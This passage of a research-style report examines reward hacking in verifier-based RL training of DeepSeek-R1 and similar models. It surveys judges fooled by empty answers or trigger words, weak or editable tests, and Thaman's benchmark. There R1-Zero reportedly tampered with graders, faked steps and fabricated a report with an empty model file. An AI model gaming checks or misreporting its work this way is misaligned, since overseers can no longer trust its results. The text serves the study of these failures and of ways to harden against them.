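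DeepSeek's helpfulness model is a different type, which scores a whole answer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models of this type, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scorer. On average they preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. All of them had weak categories, and in one, hedge stripping, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Because the test used fixed answers, it shows weaknesses that training could exploit but not how quickly it would exploit them.

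### Judges that accept empty answers

Evidence collected in *Checking the Checkers* suggests that a language-model judge can be fooled even when it has a reference answer, although Guo and colleagues describe such judges as a robust safeguard. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave judges responses with no content, such as a single colon or a generic opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 accepted 6.0%. When a model was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

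In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on MATH problems against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. R1's preference phase lasted 400 steps, which would have been long enough for a similar collapse, although the two setups are very different. The other five runs didn't collapse, so whether a model learns such a trick depends partly on chance.

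This work also supports DeepSeek's objection about retraining. The researchers fine-tuned the judge to reject the tokens that had fooled it. Average false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed this way did so again. But a new search still found tokens that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a developer who relies on a judge may have to repeat the repair whenever the model finds a new weakness. Judges can also become less accurate without any deliberate attack. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) studied rubric-based training, where a judge checks answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that a weak medical judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training, with no comparable increase for a strong judge.

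Some neural verifiers are easier to fool than others. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compared rule-based verifiers with two kinds of neural verifier. Generative verifiers write out a verdict, and simple patterns fooled them in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not the researchers had fine-tuned them. Discriminative verifiers, which output only a score, stayed robust. In RL with a fine-tuned generative verifier, the reward diverged from true accuracy at around step 450. With rules, the two didn't diverge, but the rules rejected so many correct answers that final accuracy was lower than it could have been.

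### The cost of rejecting correct answers

The main drawback of rule-based rewards is false negatives, and how many occur depends largely on how developers configure the rules. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the strictest accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. DeepSeek's published rewards may therefore behave quite differently in someone else's implementation, even one that follows the same description.

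These rejections have a modest effect on training. In *TinyV*, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Using a small neural verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to correct these errors during training raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. The verifier runs only when the rule rejects an answer, which adds 6% to the time per step. Because it can only overturn rejections, it can add false positives but not remove them. According to the survey, the verifier's false positive rate is unreported.

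A model can also change its behaviour to avoid false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a checker that rejected answers in English, and the model began answering in Chinese. This is not quite cheating, because the answers can still be correct. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero mixes languages for another reason, which is that V3-Base's training text is mostly Chinese and English.

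### Which part of the reasoning holds?

The two kinds of error can be compared with some simple algebra. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then scores $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one scores $\rho^+$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so learning depends on the gap between them:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

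A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. If $J = 0$, correct and wrong answers score the same on average and the model learns nothing. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers. For a maths rule that accepts 86% to 93% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones, $J$ is roughly 0.86 to 0.93.

The formula treats both kinds of error alike, but in practice false positives are worse. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues (2026) trained models on code and added random errors to the rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference is small because the model can't predict random errors. When errors are predictable, the model can learn to produce them, as it did with "Thought Process:", which raises $\rho^+$ during training. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that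 choosing rules for their resistance to hacking is sound because false positives do more harm than false negatives.

The evidence therefore supports DeepSeek's preference for rules in maths, where an answer key exists and a rule seldom accepts a wrong final answer. The evidence is weaker for code, because a test suite can also accept wrong programs in predictable ways. The argument about retraining also holds, because repaired judges still had exploitable weaknesses. But most of this evidence comes from small models, and none of it comes from DeepSeek's graders.

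Hacking is not inevitable with a neural judge, since some make errors that look much like those of a rule-based checker. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that AceMath-7B-RM, a neural reward model for maths, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so $J$ is about 0.59. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted, so they may be easier to spot than those a model would produce in training. The rule-based checkers that accepted only 35% to 58% of correct general-science answers have a $J$ of at most 0.35 to 0.58.

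Neural scoring may also help when all 16 answers to a question are wrong, because R1's rules then give no signal. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a process reward model only when every answer in a group had failed the rule. This avoided the hacking they saw when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward.

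## How can a model pass a rule-based check without doing the task?

A response can satisfy a rule and still fail to do the task. How this happens depends on what the rule checks. In maths it checks only the final answer, and in code it checks only how a program behaves on certain inputs. If the model can also change the grading files, it may not need to satisfy the rule at all.

### Lucky answers, weak tests and loose parsing

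The simplest way to earn an undeserved reward is to guess. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number of regions that the lines joining five points on a circle can cut it into. For two, three and four points the numbers are 2, 4 and 8, so a model might assume that the number doubles each time and answer 16. That is correct and earns the full reward, but the pattern fails at six points, which give 31 regions. *Checking the Checkers* counts such a case as a false positive only if the designers want sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer.

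Multiple-choice questions reward guessing more reliably, because a model that can't solve one still scores higher on average by picking an option than by admitting that it can't.

In coding tasks, a wrong program that looks like an honest attempt can pass an incomplete set of tests. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start its running maximum at 0 and raise it whenever it meets a larger number. It passes every test whose list includes a positive number, but returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. A lookup table like the leap-year one instead copies the test cases, so a model can write it only if it knows them. The prompt may display the cases, or training may repeat the problem often enough for the model to find them by trial and error.

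*Checking the Checkers* cites two measurements of how often weak tests accept incorrect code. Models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed.

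When a task asks for a general rule, a model may list the cases it has seen instead. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which a toxic alien plant has purple leaves and a safe one has green leaves. The intended answer is a rule such as "plants with purple leaves are toxic." The answer "Plant 1 is toxic and plant 2 is safe" fits the same examples but doesn't predict whether a third plant is toxic.

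A checker can also fail before the comparison, when it finds and reads the answer in the response. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists short, realistic programming mistakes of this kind. If a checker takes the first number it finds, a response that mentions 12 in passing and concludes 15 gets full marks when the correct answer is 12. If a checker treats printed text as evidence that a program works, the program can print the expected result without computing it. Loose tolerances can also let wrong answers pass. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one audit of maths checkers found a configuration that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

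Ray wrote deliberately faulty and stricter versions of several verifiers and tested both on the same adversarial responses, a technique known as fuzzing. The faulty maths verifier accepted 83.2% of the wrong responses and the faulty code verifier accepted 55.7%, while the strict versions accepted none. These rates depend on the faults Ray chose, so they don't estimate how often working checkers fail. A more useful result is that math-verify, an existing open-source maths checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the correct value but didn't mark it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on the algebra library sympy accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer formats.

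Ray's experiments used a simple search program, not a language model, to try response templates, keep the ones that scored well and alter them. The average reward from the faulty maths verifier reached 0.967, but the stricter verifier accepted only 15.4% of the same responses. The search shows that seeking higher rewards leads to responses that exploit the fault, but a language model starts from the responses it already tends to give and might produce such responses far less often.

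A model answering a maths question doesn't have the access it would need to interfere with the grader, but a coding agent often works in a folder that holds both the program and its tests. The agent may be able to change the tests, the settings that control how they run, or the data that define the problem. If it can, passing the tests is weak evidence that the program works.

### Renaming the trains

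Helff and colleagues studied in most detail how models give a list instead of a rule. Their tasks come from a benchmark in which a model reads facts about trains, such as the colours of their cars, and is told which trains are eastbound and which are westbound. It has to write a short logical rule that explains the difference. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, so the intended rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

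The ordinary verifier applies the model's response to the given trains and checks the resulting labels, so it also accepts a response that just states that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. To find such responses, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, with train0 becoming t1 and train1 becoming t2, but kept the colours and all other properties the same. They then ran the model's original response on the renamed task. A rule about red cars still works there, but a list of labels fails because train0 no longer exists. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one.

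The test needs only the model's output, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret. But it catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A response that listed each train by its combination of colours and lengths would pass both checks without expressing a general rule, so the counts are best read as a minimum.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 20 levels of difficulty. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as not trained by RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral reasoning models, took no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini, which has an effort setting that controls how long it reasons before answering, took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The paper's detailed table instead gives 83 for GPT-5-mini at high effort and totals of 41 and 459 for the easier and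 harder levels.

Some shortcuts openly listed the eastbound trains. Others looked like rules but identified those trains by the names of particular cars, which is a less obvious way of listing them. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training may favour concealment. The outputs alone don't show that, because a model asked for a rule would tend to write something that looks like one anyway.

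The difference between kinds of model is also less clear than the zeros suggest. GPT-5-nano took 368 of the shortcuts, while the full GPT-5 took 4. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains these models, so Helff and colleagues had to assume which ones were trained by RLVR. The results are mixed for models whose training is public. Olmo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both trained by RLVR, took no shortcuts, but Olmo-3.1, which had a longer RLVR phase, took 13. More reasoning also led to more real solutions. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the hardest quarter of the tasks rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at high effort.

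The training experiment is better evidence about cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, with the same settings except that one copy was rewarded using the ordinary check and the other using the renamed one. When the ordinary check set the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. When the renamed check set the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

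So a better verifier rule was enough to remove the problem in this experiment, which covered one domain and one small model. Helff and colleagues did not test R1.

### Training on weak tests and editable ones

Renaming exposes a fault that the researchers knew about in advance, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined the faults that come with an existing set of tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before the data existed. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of these problems in ten runs of 400 steps each, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in the other five.

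The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but barely reduced the model's ability. On held-out problems graded with the extra tests, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand.

Zhang then inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% were really wrong. The others failed because the extra tests were faulty, so a larger test suite isn't a perfect standard either. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. This suggests that RL rewarded errors the model was already making rather than teaching it new ones. For two other small models, one of them DeepSeek's older deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, 45.37% and 62.78% of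 the false positives were really wrong.

Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. Problems with a high count tended to have more false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could therefore find the weakest tests with little compute before starting RL. Zhang limits these conclusions to short runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. R1-Zero is hundreds of times larger and trained for 26 times as many steps.

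A model that can edit the test can pass it without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test that checks its solution, and it can rewrite both. The training reward (the proxy) is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues compute the true reward separately and keep it out of training, so they can count every case in which a model passes by cheating.

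The researchers first trained eight models with RL alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the real task. The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning before RL could change this. They collected solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on these solutions, some models that had not cheated before began to cheat during RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, and their performance on the real task got worse. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

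This matters more for R1 than for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on solutions that had passed its rules, and such a filter lets through cheating solutions as readily as honest ones. R1-Zero had no fine-tuning stage, so its starting habits came from pre-training. But the danger in Countdown-Code arises because the model can edit the test, and most of DeepSeek's fine-tuning problems had nothing comparable.

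Other work has found ways to reduce this cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game with demonstrations, 10% of which involved cheating. A model trained with ordinary RL quickly learned to exploit the test. Adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations kept cheating minimal, and the resulting model nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Here a neural reward protected a rule-based one, the reverse of DeepSeek's general argument, but the method depends on mostly honest demonstrations. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied larger code repositories. Cheating rose sharply from about step 72 when they left faulty checks in place, and nearly vanished when another model repaired the checks during training. They had first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of cheating, so the runs are better evidence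 about the repair than about how often cheating arises by itself.

### Does RL tolerate a faulty verifier?

Zhang found that verifier errors did little harm, while Khalifa and colleagues found that they did a great deal. Other researchers also disagree about whether RL tolerates these errors or amplifies them.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate some wrong verdicts. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and deliberately reversed some of the verdicts. With up to 20% reversed, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of training without errors. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. The estimates are uncertain (at 20%, the confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better), so Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold.

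In these runs, an error reversed the verdicts on all the answers to a question at once. Under GRPO, this flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If it happens to 20% of questions, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of what it would be without errors, and it still points the right way. Errors in the verdicts on individual answers did more damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when errors reversed all the verdicts for a question.

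Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a theory of why random errors do limited harm. Let $w$ be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ the standard deviation of the scores. Under GRPO, in their simplified model,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $J$ is the gap introduced earlier, 1 minus the verifier's two error rates. A positive $J$ below 1 slows learning without changing where it ends. Real training runs stop before the theoretical end point, which is one reason why noisy runs often finish lower in practice.

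The theory assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. Suppose a checker grades correctly except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. Honest attempts are right 30% of the time, and answers with the phrase are always wrong. If the untrained model uses the phrase in one answer in a thousand, the checker accepts only about 0.14% of wrong answers and $J$ is above 0.99, so an auditor would call it nearly perfect. But answers with the phrase always score 1, while honest attempts average 0.3, so training favours the phrase. Once the phrase appears in 90% of answers, the checker accepts about 93% of wrong answers and $J$ has fallen to about 0.07.

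A model can't make a checker's random errors more likely, but it may be able to trigger systematic errors, because they depend on the question or the answer rather than on chance. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of error into a checker for arithmetic problems with long decimals and trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

| Error built into the checker | What happened in training |
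|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common layout | Slower learning, as the model first drops that layout |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the correct one | Learning stalls, with almost every answer accepted by about step 50 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Learning stalls, at 64.3% accuracy |
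| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker |

A model can write the trigger word "Certainly!" and then solve the problem as before. With the trigger word "python", the model began writing code and inventing its output, since nothing ran the code, instead of doing the arithmetic that had worked. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the damage depended on the trigger's reward multiplied by how often the untrained model already produced the trigger. The model never learned to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

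Most of the dispute comes from mixing random errors with persistent ones. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, and they point out that this doesn't model a checker that keeps making the same mistake. In Countdown-Code, a cheat works every time. Zhang's result is harder to explain this way, because weak tests accept the same wrong program every time but still did little harm.

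Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that because a model uses the same weights for every question, rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes it more likely on all of them, while rejecting it makes it less likely. Whether the model learns a wrong answer would then depend on how many questions accept it. They tested this on a tiny network with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits, for which they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. In every run, the checker accepted one planted wrong answer per question, so its error rate stayed the same, but they varied how many questions shared the same planted answer.

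Before training, about 12.8% of the accepted answers were planted wrong answers. When each question had its own planted answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 questions shared one planted answer, the average share rose to 16.0%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At a learning rate three times higher, its share rose in all ten runs. Giving each question its own copy of the network removed the pattern.

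The researchers also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a checker. One removed an error that all the questions shared, and the other removed errors specific to single questions. The resulting models differed in accuracy by 38 percentage points at the higher learning rate and by 8 at the lower one.

On this account, the faults Zhang studied did little harm because each affected only one problem, while the Countdown-Code cheat spread because it worked on every problem. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on a language model. It also doesn't fit Zhang's data exactly, since it predicts that false positives will decline and Zhang's held steady.

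The evidence for tolerance of bad verifiers has another weakness, the narrow choice of models. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. In one experiment that the survey describes, completely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one possible explanation is contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. A model whose earlier training included the answers may improve under almost any reward, which would look like tolerance.

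A developer can't tell from the reward alone which of these situations a training run is in. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the share of answers the verifier accepts as $a$ and the share of those that are wrong as $h$, and assume it never rejects a correct answer. The reward is then $a$, and the true success rate is $a(1-h)$. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever

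$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt}, \quad \frac{da}{dt} > 0.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts half of a model's answers and a tenth of the accepted answers are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. If the verifier later accepts 80% of answers and half of those are wrong, the average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of correct answers has fallen to 40%.

Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of questions, answers and scores can't reveal whether wrong answers are passing the check, because the verifier gives the same scores whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. Detecting the errors requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of some accepted answers. In their experiments, which included a language model, a correction based on such audits reduced accepted errors while increasing correct answers. Monitoring can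 still help, because a reader who can recognise a wrong program also provides outside information.

### Which of these were open to R1-Zero?

The following is inferred from the experiments above and DeepSeek's description of the training, not from inspecting the answers that R1-Zero's rules accepted.

R1-Zero wrote a single response to each question and had no shell in which to run programs or edit files, which ruled out most ways of interfering with the grader. In maths, science and logic, the rule checked the final answer as text, and R1-Zero couldn't change the answer key. In code, the verifier ran programs the model had written, so a program might have been able to affect its own result if the test system was badly isolated. DeepSeek's account of the tests doesn't make clear how well it was isolated. Even so, the model would have had to find such a trick without seeing the system, which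 is much harder than editing a visible file.

R1-Zero probably also couldn't pass by listing cases instead of giving a rule. Its logic problems asked for an option or a number, so a list wouldn't have fit the answer format. The nearest equivalent is a program that hard-codes the answers to the test cases. The tests for the competition problems were hidden, so the model couldn't copy them, and it couldn't easily have found them by trial and error. Each problem came up only about 1.6 to 4 times on average, depending on the true size of the dataset. The bug-fixing problems may be an exception, because the model could have fitted its correction to the unit tests if the prompt included them.

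DeepSeek's maths checker had to recognise equivalent expressions, so a model could in principle have exploited lenient parsing. But rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong final answer, and Khalifa and colleagues argue that matching answers in maths leaves almost no loophole. R1-Zero's large gains on the AIME also suggest that the checker had no serious fault, since one that accepted near misses or a popular phrase would have stalled learning, as happened to Egashira and colleagues. A small fault affecting a few types of problem could still have gone unnoticed.

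Guessing was the biggest loophole, because DeepSeek's science questions were multiple choice. If the model guessed at random in all 16 of its answers to a question, at least one would be correct about 99% of the time with four options and 88% with eight. With 16 random guesses at an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, at least one would be correct only about 1.6% of the time. The correct option varies from question to question, so guessing can't teach the model to prefer a particular letter. But answering always has a higher expected reward than not answering, and GRPO applies the reward to the whole response, so lucky guesses would reinforce the confident explanations that accompany them. This could weaken the model's reasoning on hard science questions without lowering its measured accuracy.

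R1-Zero could also have been rewarded for wrong programs that passed incomplete tests. Zhang's results suggest that faults in the tests for individual problems would have done limited damage, though R1-Zero was a far larger model and trained for far longer. Faults common to many problems are more worrying if Li and colleagues are right. If the hidden tests often left out empty inputs, for example, programs that ignored them would have passed on thousands of problems, and training would have done little to discourage the habit. DeepSeek could check for this by running R1-Zero's rewarded programs against a larger set of tests, as Zhang did, and reading a sample of those that fail.

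## What did outside tests of R1 and R1-Zero find?

DeepSeek hasn't published the answers that its rules rewarded, so outsiders can't run that check themselves. But they can download the finished models and test whether they take shortcuts. Two evaluations looked for cheating directly, and they seem to disagree. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025) reports that reviewers noticed no cheating in some of R1's attempts at research tasks. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded shortcuts in 13.9% of R1-Zero's runs and 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3's.

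Other researchers tested R1's written proofs and whether its chain of thought mentions what influenced an answer. Although these tests don't measure reward hacking, the first relates to the worry that training on final answers taught R1 to neglect the reasoning, and the second to the worry that a person reading R1's reasoning would miss a hack.

### METR's review of R1's runs

METR, an organisation unaffiliated with DeepSeek, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks without human help. It used a copy of R1 that another company hosted. METR ran R1 as an agent, meaning that the model issues commands to a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. A program called a scaffold passes the commands and results between them.

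One set of tasks, RE-Bench, consists of machine learning research problems in which the agent starts with a working program and has to improve it. The starting program scores 0, and a reference solution that took an expert much longer than eight hours scores 1. The agent can use a command that displays its current score, which is the kind of feedback a model would need to exploit a flaw in the scoring. METR ran R1 at least seven times on each of six problems. It dropped a seventh because models often did well on it by picking lucky numbers, and METR's practice of keeping the best of several runs would have magnified the luck. With 16 hours per problem, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile.

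METR had seen other models cheat on these tasks by using forbidden functions or by storing results in advance to make their code appear faster. It therefore did a "brief manual review" of some of the RE-Bench runs and didn't notice R1 cheating. An earlier METR report, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, found no cheating by V3 in the same kind of review.

METR doesn't say how many runs it read, which affects how strong the result is. R1 made at least 42 runs. If the reviewers read 42 and found no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence, and if they read only ten, it could be as high as 26%. Both figures assume that a brief reading would catch every case.

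R1 was also a poor agent. It had no built-in way of calling tools, so METR told it to write its commands in marked blocks of text. R1 sometimes wrote no command or several at once. It also sometimes called a tool in its chain of thought and made up the output, although no tool had run. It rarely recovered from its own mistakes and failed to fix its code over repeated attempts. METR notes that in many runs R1 did very little. To fake a speed-up, an agent has to work out how the timing works and write code that defeats it. A model that can't debug its own code may be unable to do this, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that R1 wouldn't cheat.

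R1's invented tool results resemble those of the model that Egashira and colleagues rewarded for writing "python". That model's inventions earned a reward, but METR treats R1's as hallucinations and doesn't suggest that they raised its score. R1's training is a likely source of the habit, since it had no tools for its reasoning problems and could only "run" a program by imagining the result.

METR's broader measure also showed little difference between R1 and V3. METR gave the models tasks that human experts had timed or whose length it had estimated, then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This was slightly over 35 minutes for R1 and slightly under 33 for V3. METR's earlier report put V3 at about 30 minutes on a somewhat different set of tasks. METR found the two-minute gain surprising because R1 had beaten V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and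 38 on Codeforces, two measures of competition programming.

That gap has a simpler explanation than gaming, which would mean R1 had learned to pass programming tests without learning to program. Competition problems are close to what R1 trained on, whereas METR's tasks require it to use tools and recover from errors, and DeepSeek did no large-scale RL on work of that kind. R1's gains were also modest on two benchmarks of more practical programming, at 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3 on Aider-Polyglot. METR speculates that basic training as an agent could improve R1 significantly. It adds that R1 attempted slightly more tasks than the other models, and that the gap between R1 and V3 was smaller on another set of tasks.

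### A benchmark built around shortcuts

Thaman designed the Reward Hacking Benchmark to test whether a model takes a shortcut when an honest solution is also available. It covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model works as an agent and has 15 minutes per task in a sealed environment with a command line, a Python interpreter and file access but no internet. The instructions tell the model to complete the task in a certain file and save the results to a given location. They don't mention cheating, monitoring or evaluation.

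The main tasks fall into four families of six steps each. The agent can check its own work on the first four steps, such as cleaning data or finding records. The last two depend on hidden data or on measurements that only the grader makes. Models attempt the steps both separately and in chains, where each step needs the previous step's output.

| Family | What the agent has to do | R1-Zero's exploit rate | DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate |
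|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Clean event logs, then train and evaluate a small model on them | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Log forensics | Trace a fault through a large service log and write a script to fix it | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Performance optimisation | Make a program faster without changing its results | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-file reconstruction | Rebuild a dataset from fragments and repair errors | 13.5% | 0.5% |
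| Overall | | 13.9% | 0.6% |

A grader outside the sealed environment recomputes the correct result and decides whether the agent succeeded. A separate set of fixed rules checks a log of the agent's commands and file use for exploits. Thaman sorts the exploits into six categories. An agent may read the answer in a file next to the task (leakage), edit the code that measures it (tampering), or fake a required earlier step (sequence manipulation). It may also exploit a weak format check, hard-code the visible test cases, or crash the grader to avoid a bad score.

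The classifier is also a rule-based check, so it can raise false alarms and miss exploits. Thaman audited 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, in which the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. This supports R1-Zero's rate more than V3's, because an audit of 50 runs can't rule out missed exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is ten times V3's measured rate.

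Some of the exploits are also debatable. In one log task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, which took two commands instead of the roughly eight needed to do the work honestly. The answers were right and the instructions hadn't forbidden using the file, so it isn't obvious that this counts as reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Leakage like this was the main category for V3, but R1-Zero's main categories were sequence manipulation and tampering, which are much harder to defend as honest work.

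R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models. OpenAI's o3 came next at 11.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were at 0%. Although R1-Zero cheated most often, it was also competent, succeeding on 81.2% of tasks by the grader's recomputation, slightly more than V3's 77.8%.

Thaman also prepared a hard version of each step, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Every model's exploit rate rose, including R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3% and V3's from 0.6% to 3.9%. In chains, exploit rates jumped at length five, where the agent first has to produce something that it can't check. Thaman concludes that a model turns to a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the honest work. If so, V3's near-zero rate on the standard tasks reflects the tasks' lower difficulty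 as well as V3's training.

### The fabricated report

In Thaman's example, R1-Zero had to build a small machine learning model in five stages and report its performance. According to Thaman, R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions and worked out that it looked only for a report with three numbers and a file with the model's name. It then made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file as the model. The submission passed the automatic check, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it. R1-Zero wrote in its reasoning that it was putting a valid submission first because time was short.

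This is a clear case of reward hacking if it happened as described, but the evidence for the details is shaky. In the main text, Thaman presents the example as an episode from the evaluation and writes that the appendix reproduces reasoning excerpts verbatim. But in the appendix, which includes the same scenario, Thaman describes the excerpts as "synthetic reconstructions" of recurring patterns. The example also doesn't match the benchmark's description of that step, in which the agent has to save its results under a different file name and the grader verifies the trained model, so an empty file shouldn't have passed. The episode is better read as an illustration of the type of exploit than as a transcript.

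The same caution applies to Thaman's finding that, among models that show their chain of thought, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification there. The figure may be right, but readers can't confirm it from the published excerpts.

### What hardening changed

Thaman tried four hardening measures, separately and together, to close off the shortcuts. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with all four in place, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

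| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that have to carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files next to the task | 4.1% |
| Strict format checks and a protected grader | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Most of these measures restrict the environment without changing the task. They remove chances to cheat but don't make a model more honest. The fall to 0.8% reflects this, since an agent can't copy answers from a file that no longer exists. Removing those chances still helps developers who train agents with rule-based rewards, because a model can't learn a shortcut that it can't take during training.

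Thaman gives the hardened rate only as an average, so R1-Zero's own rate under hardening is unknown. The starting figure of 6.5% is also hard to trace, because the 13 models' separate exploit rates average 4.6%. The higher figure may include the hard tasks or the chains, on which models exploit more, but Thaman doesn't explain the difference.

### Does the comparison isolate the rewards?

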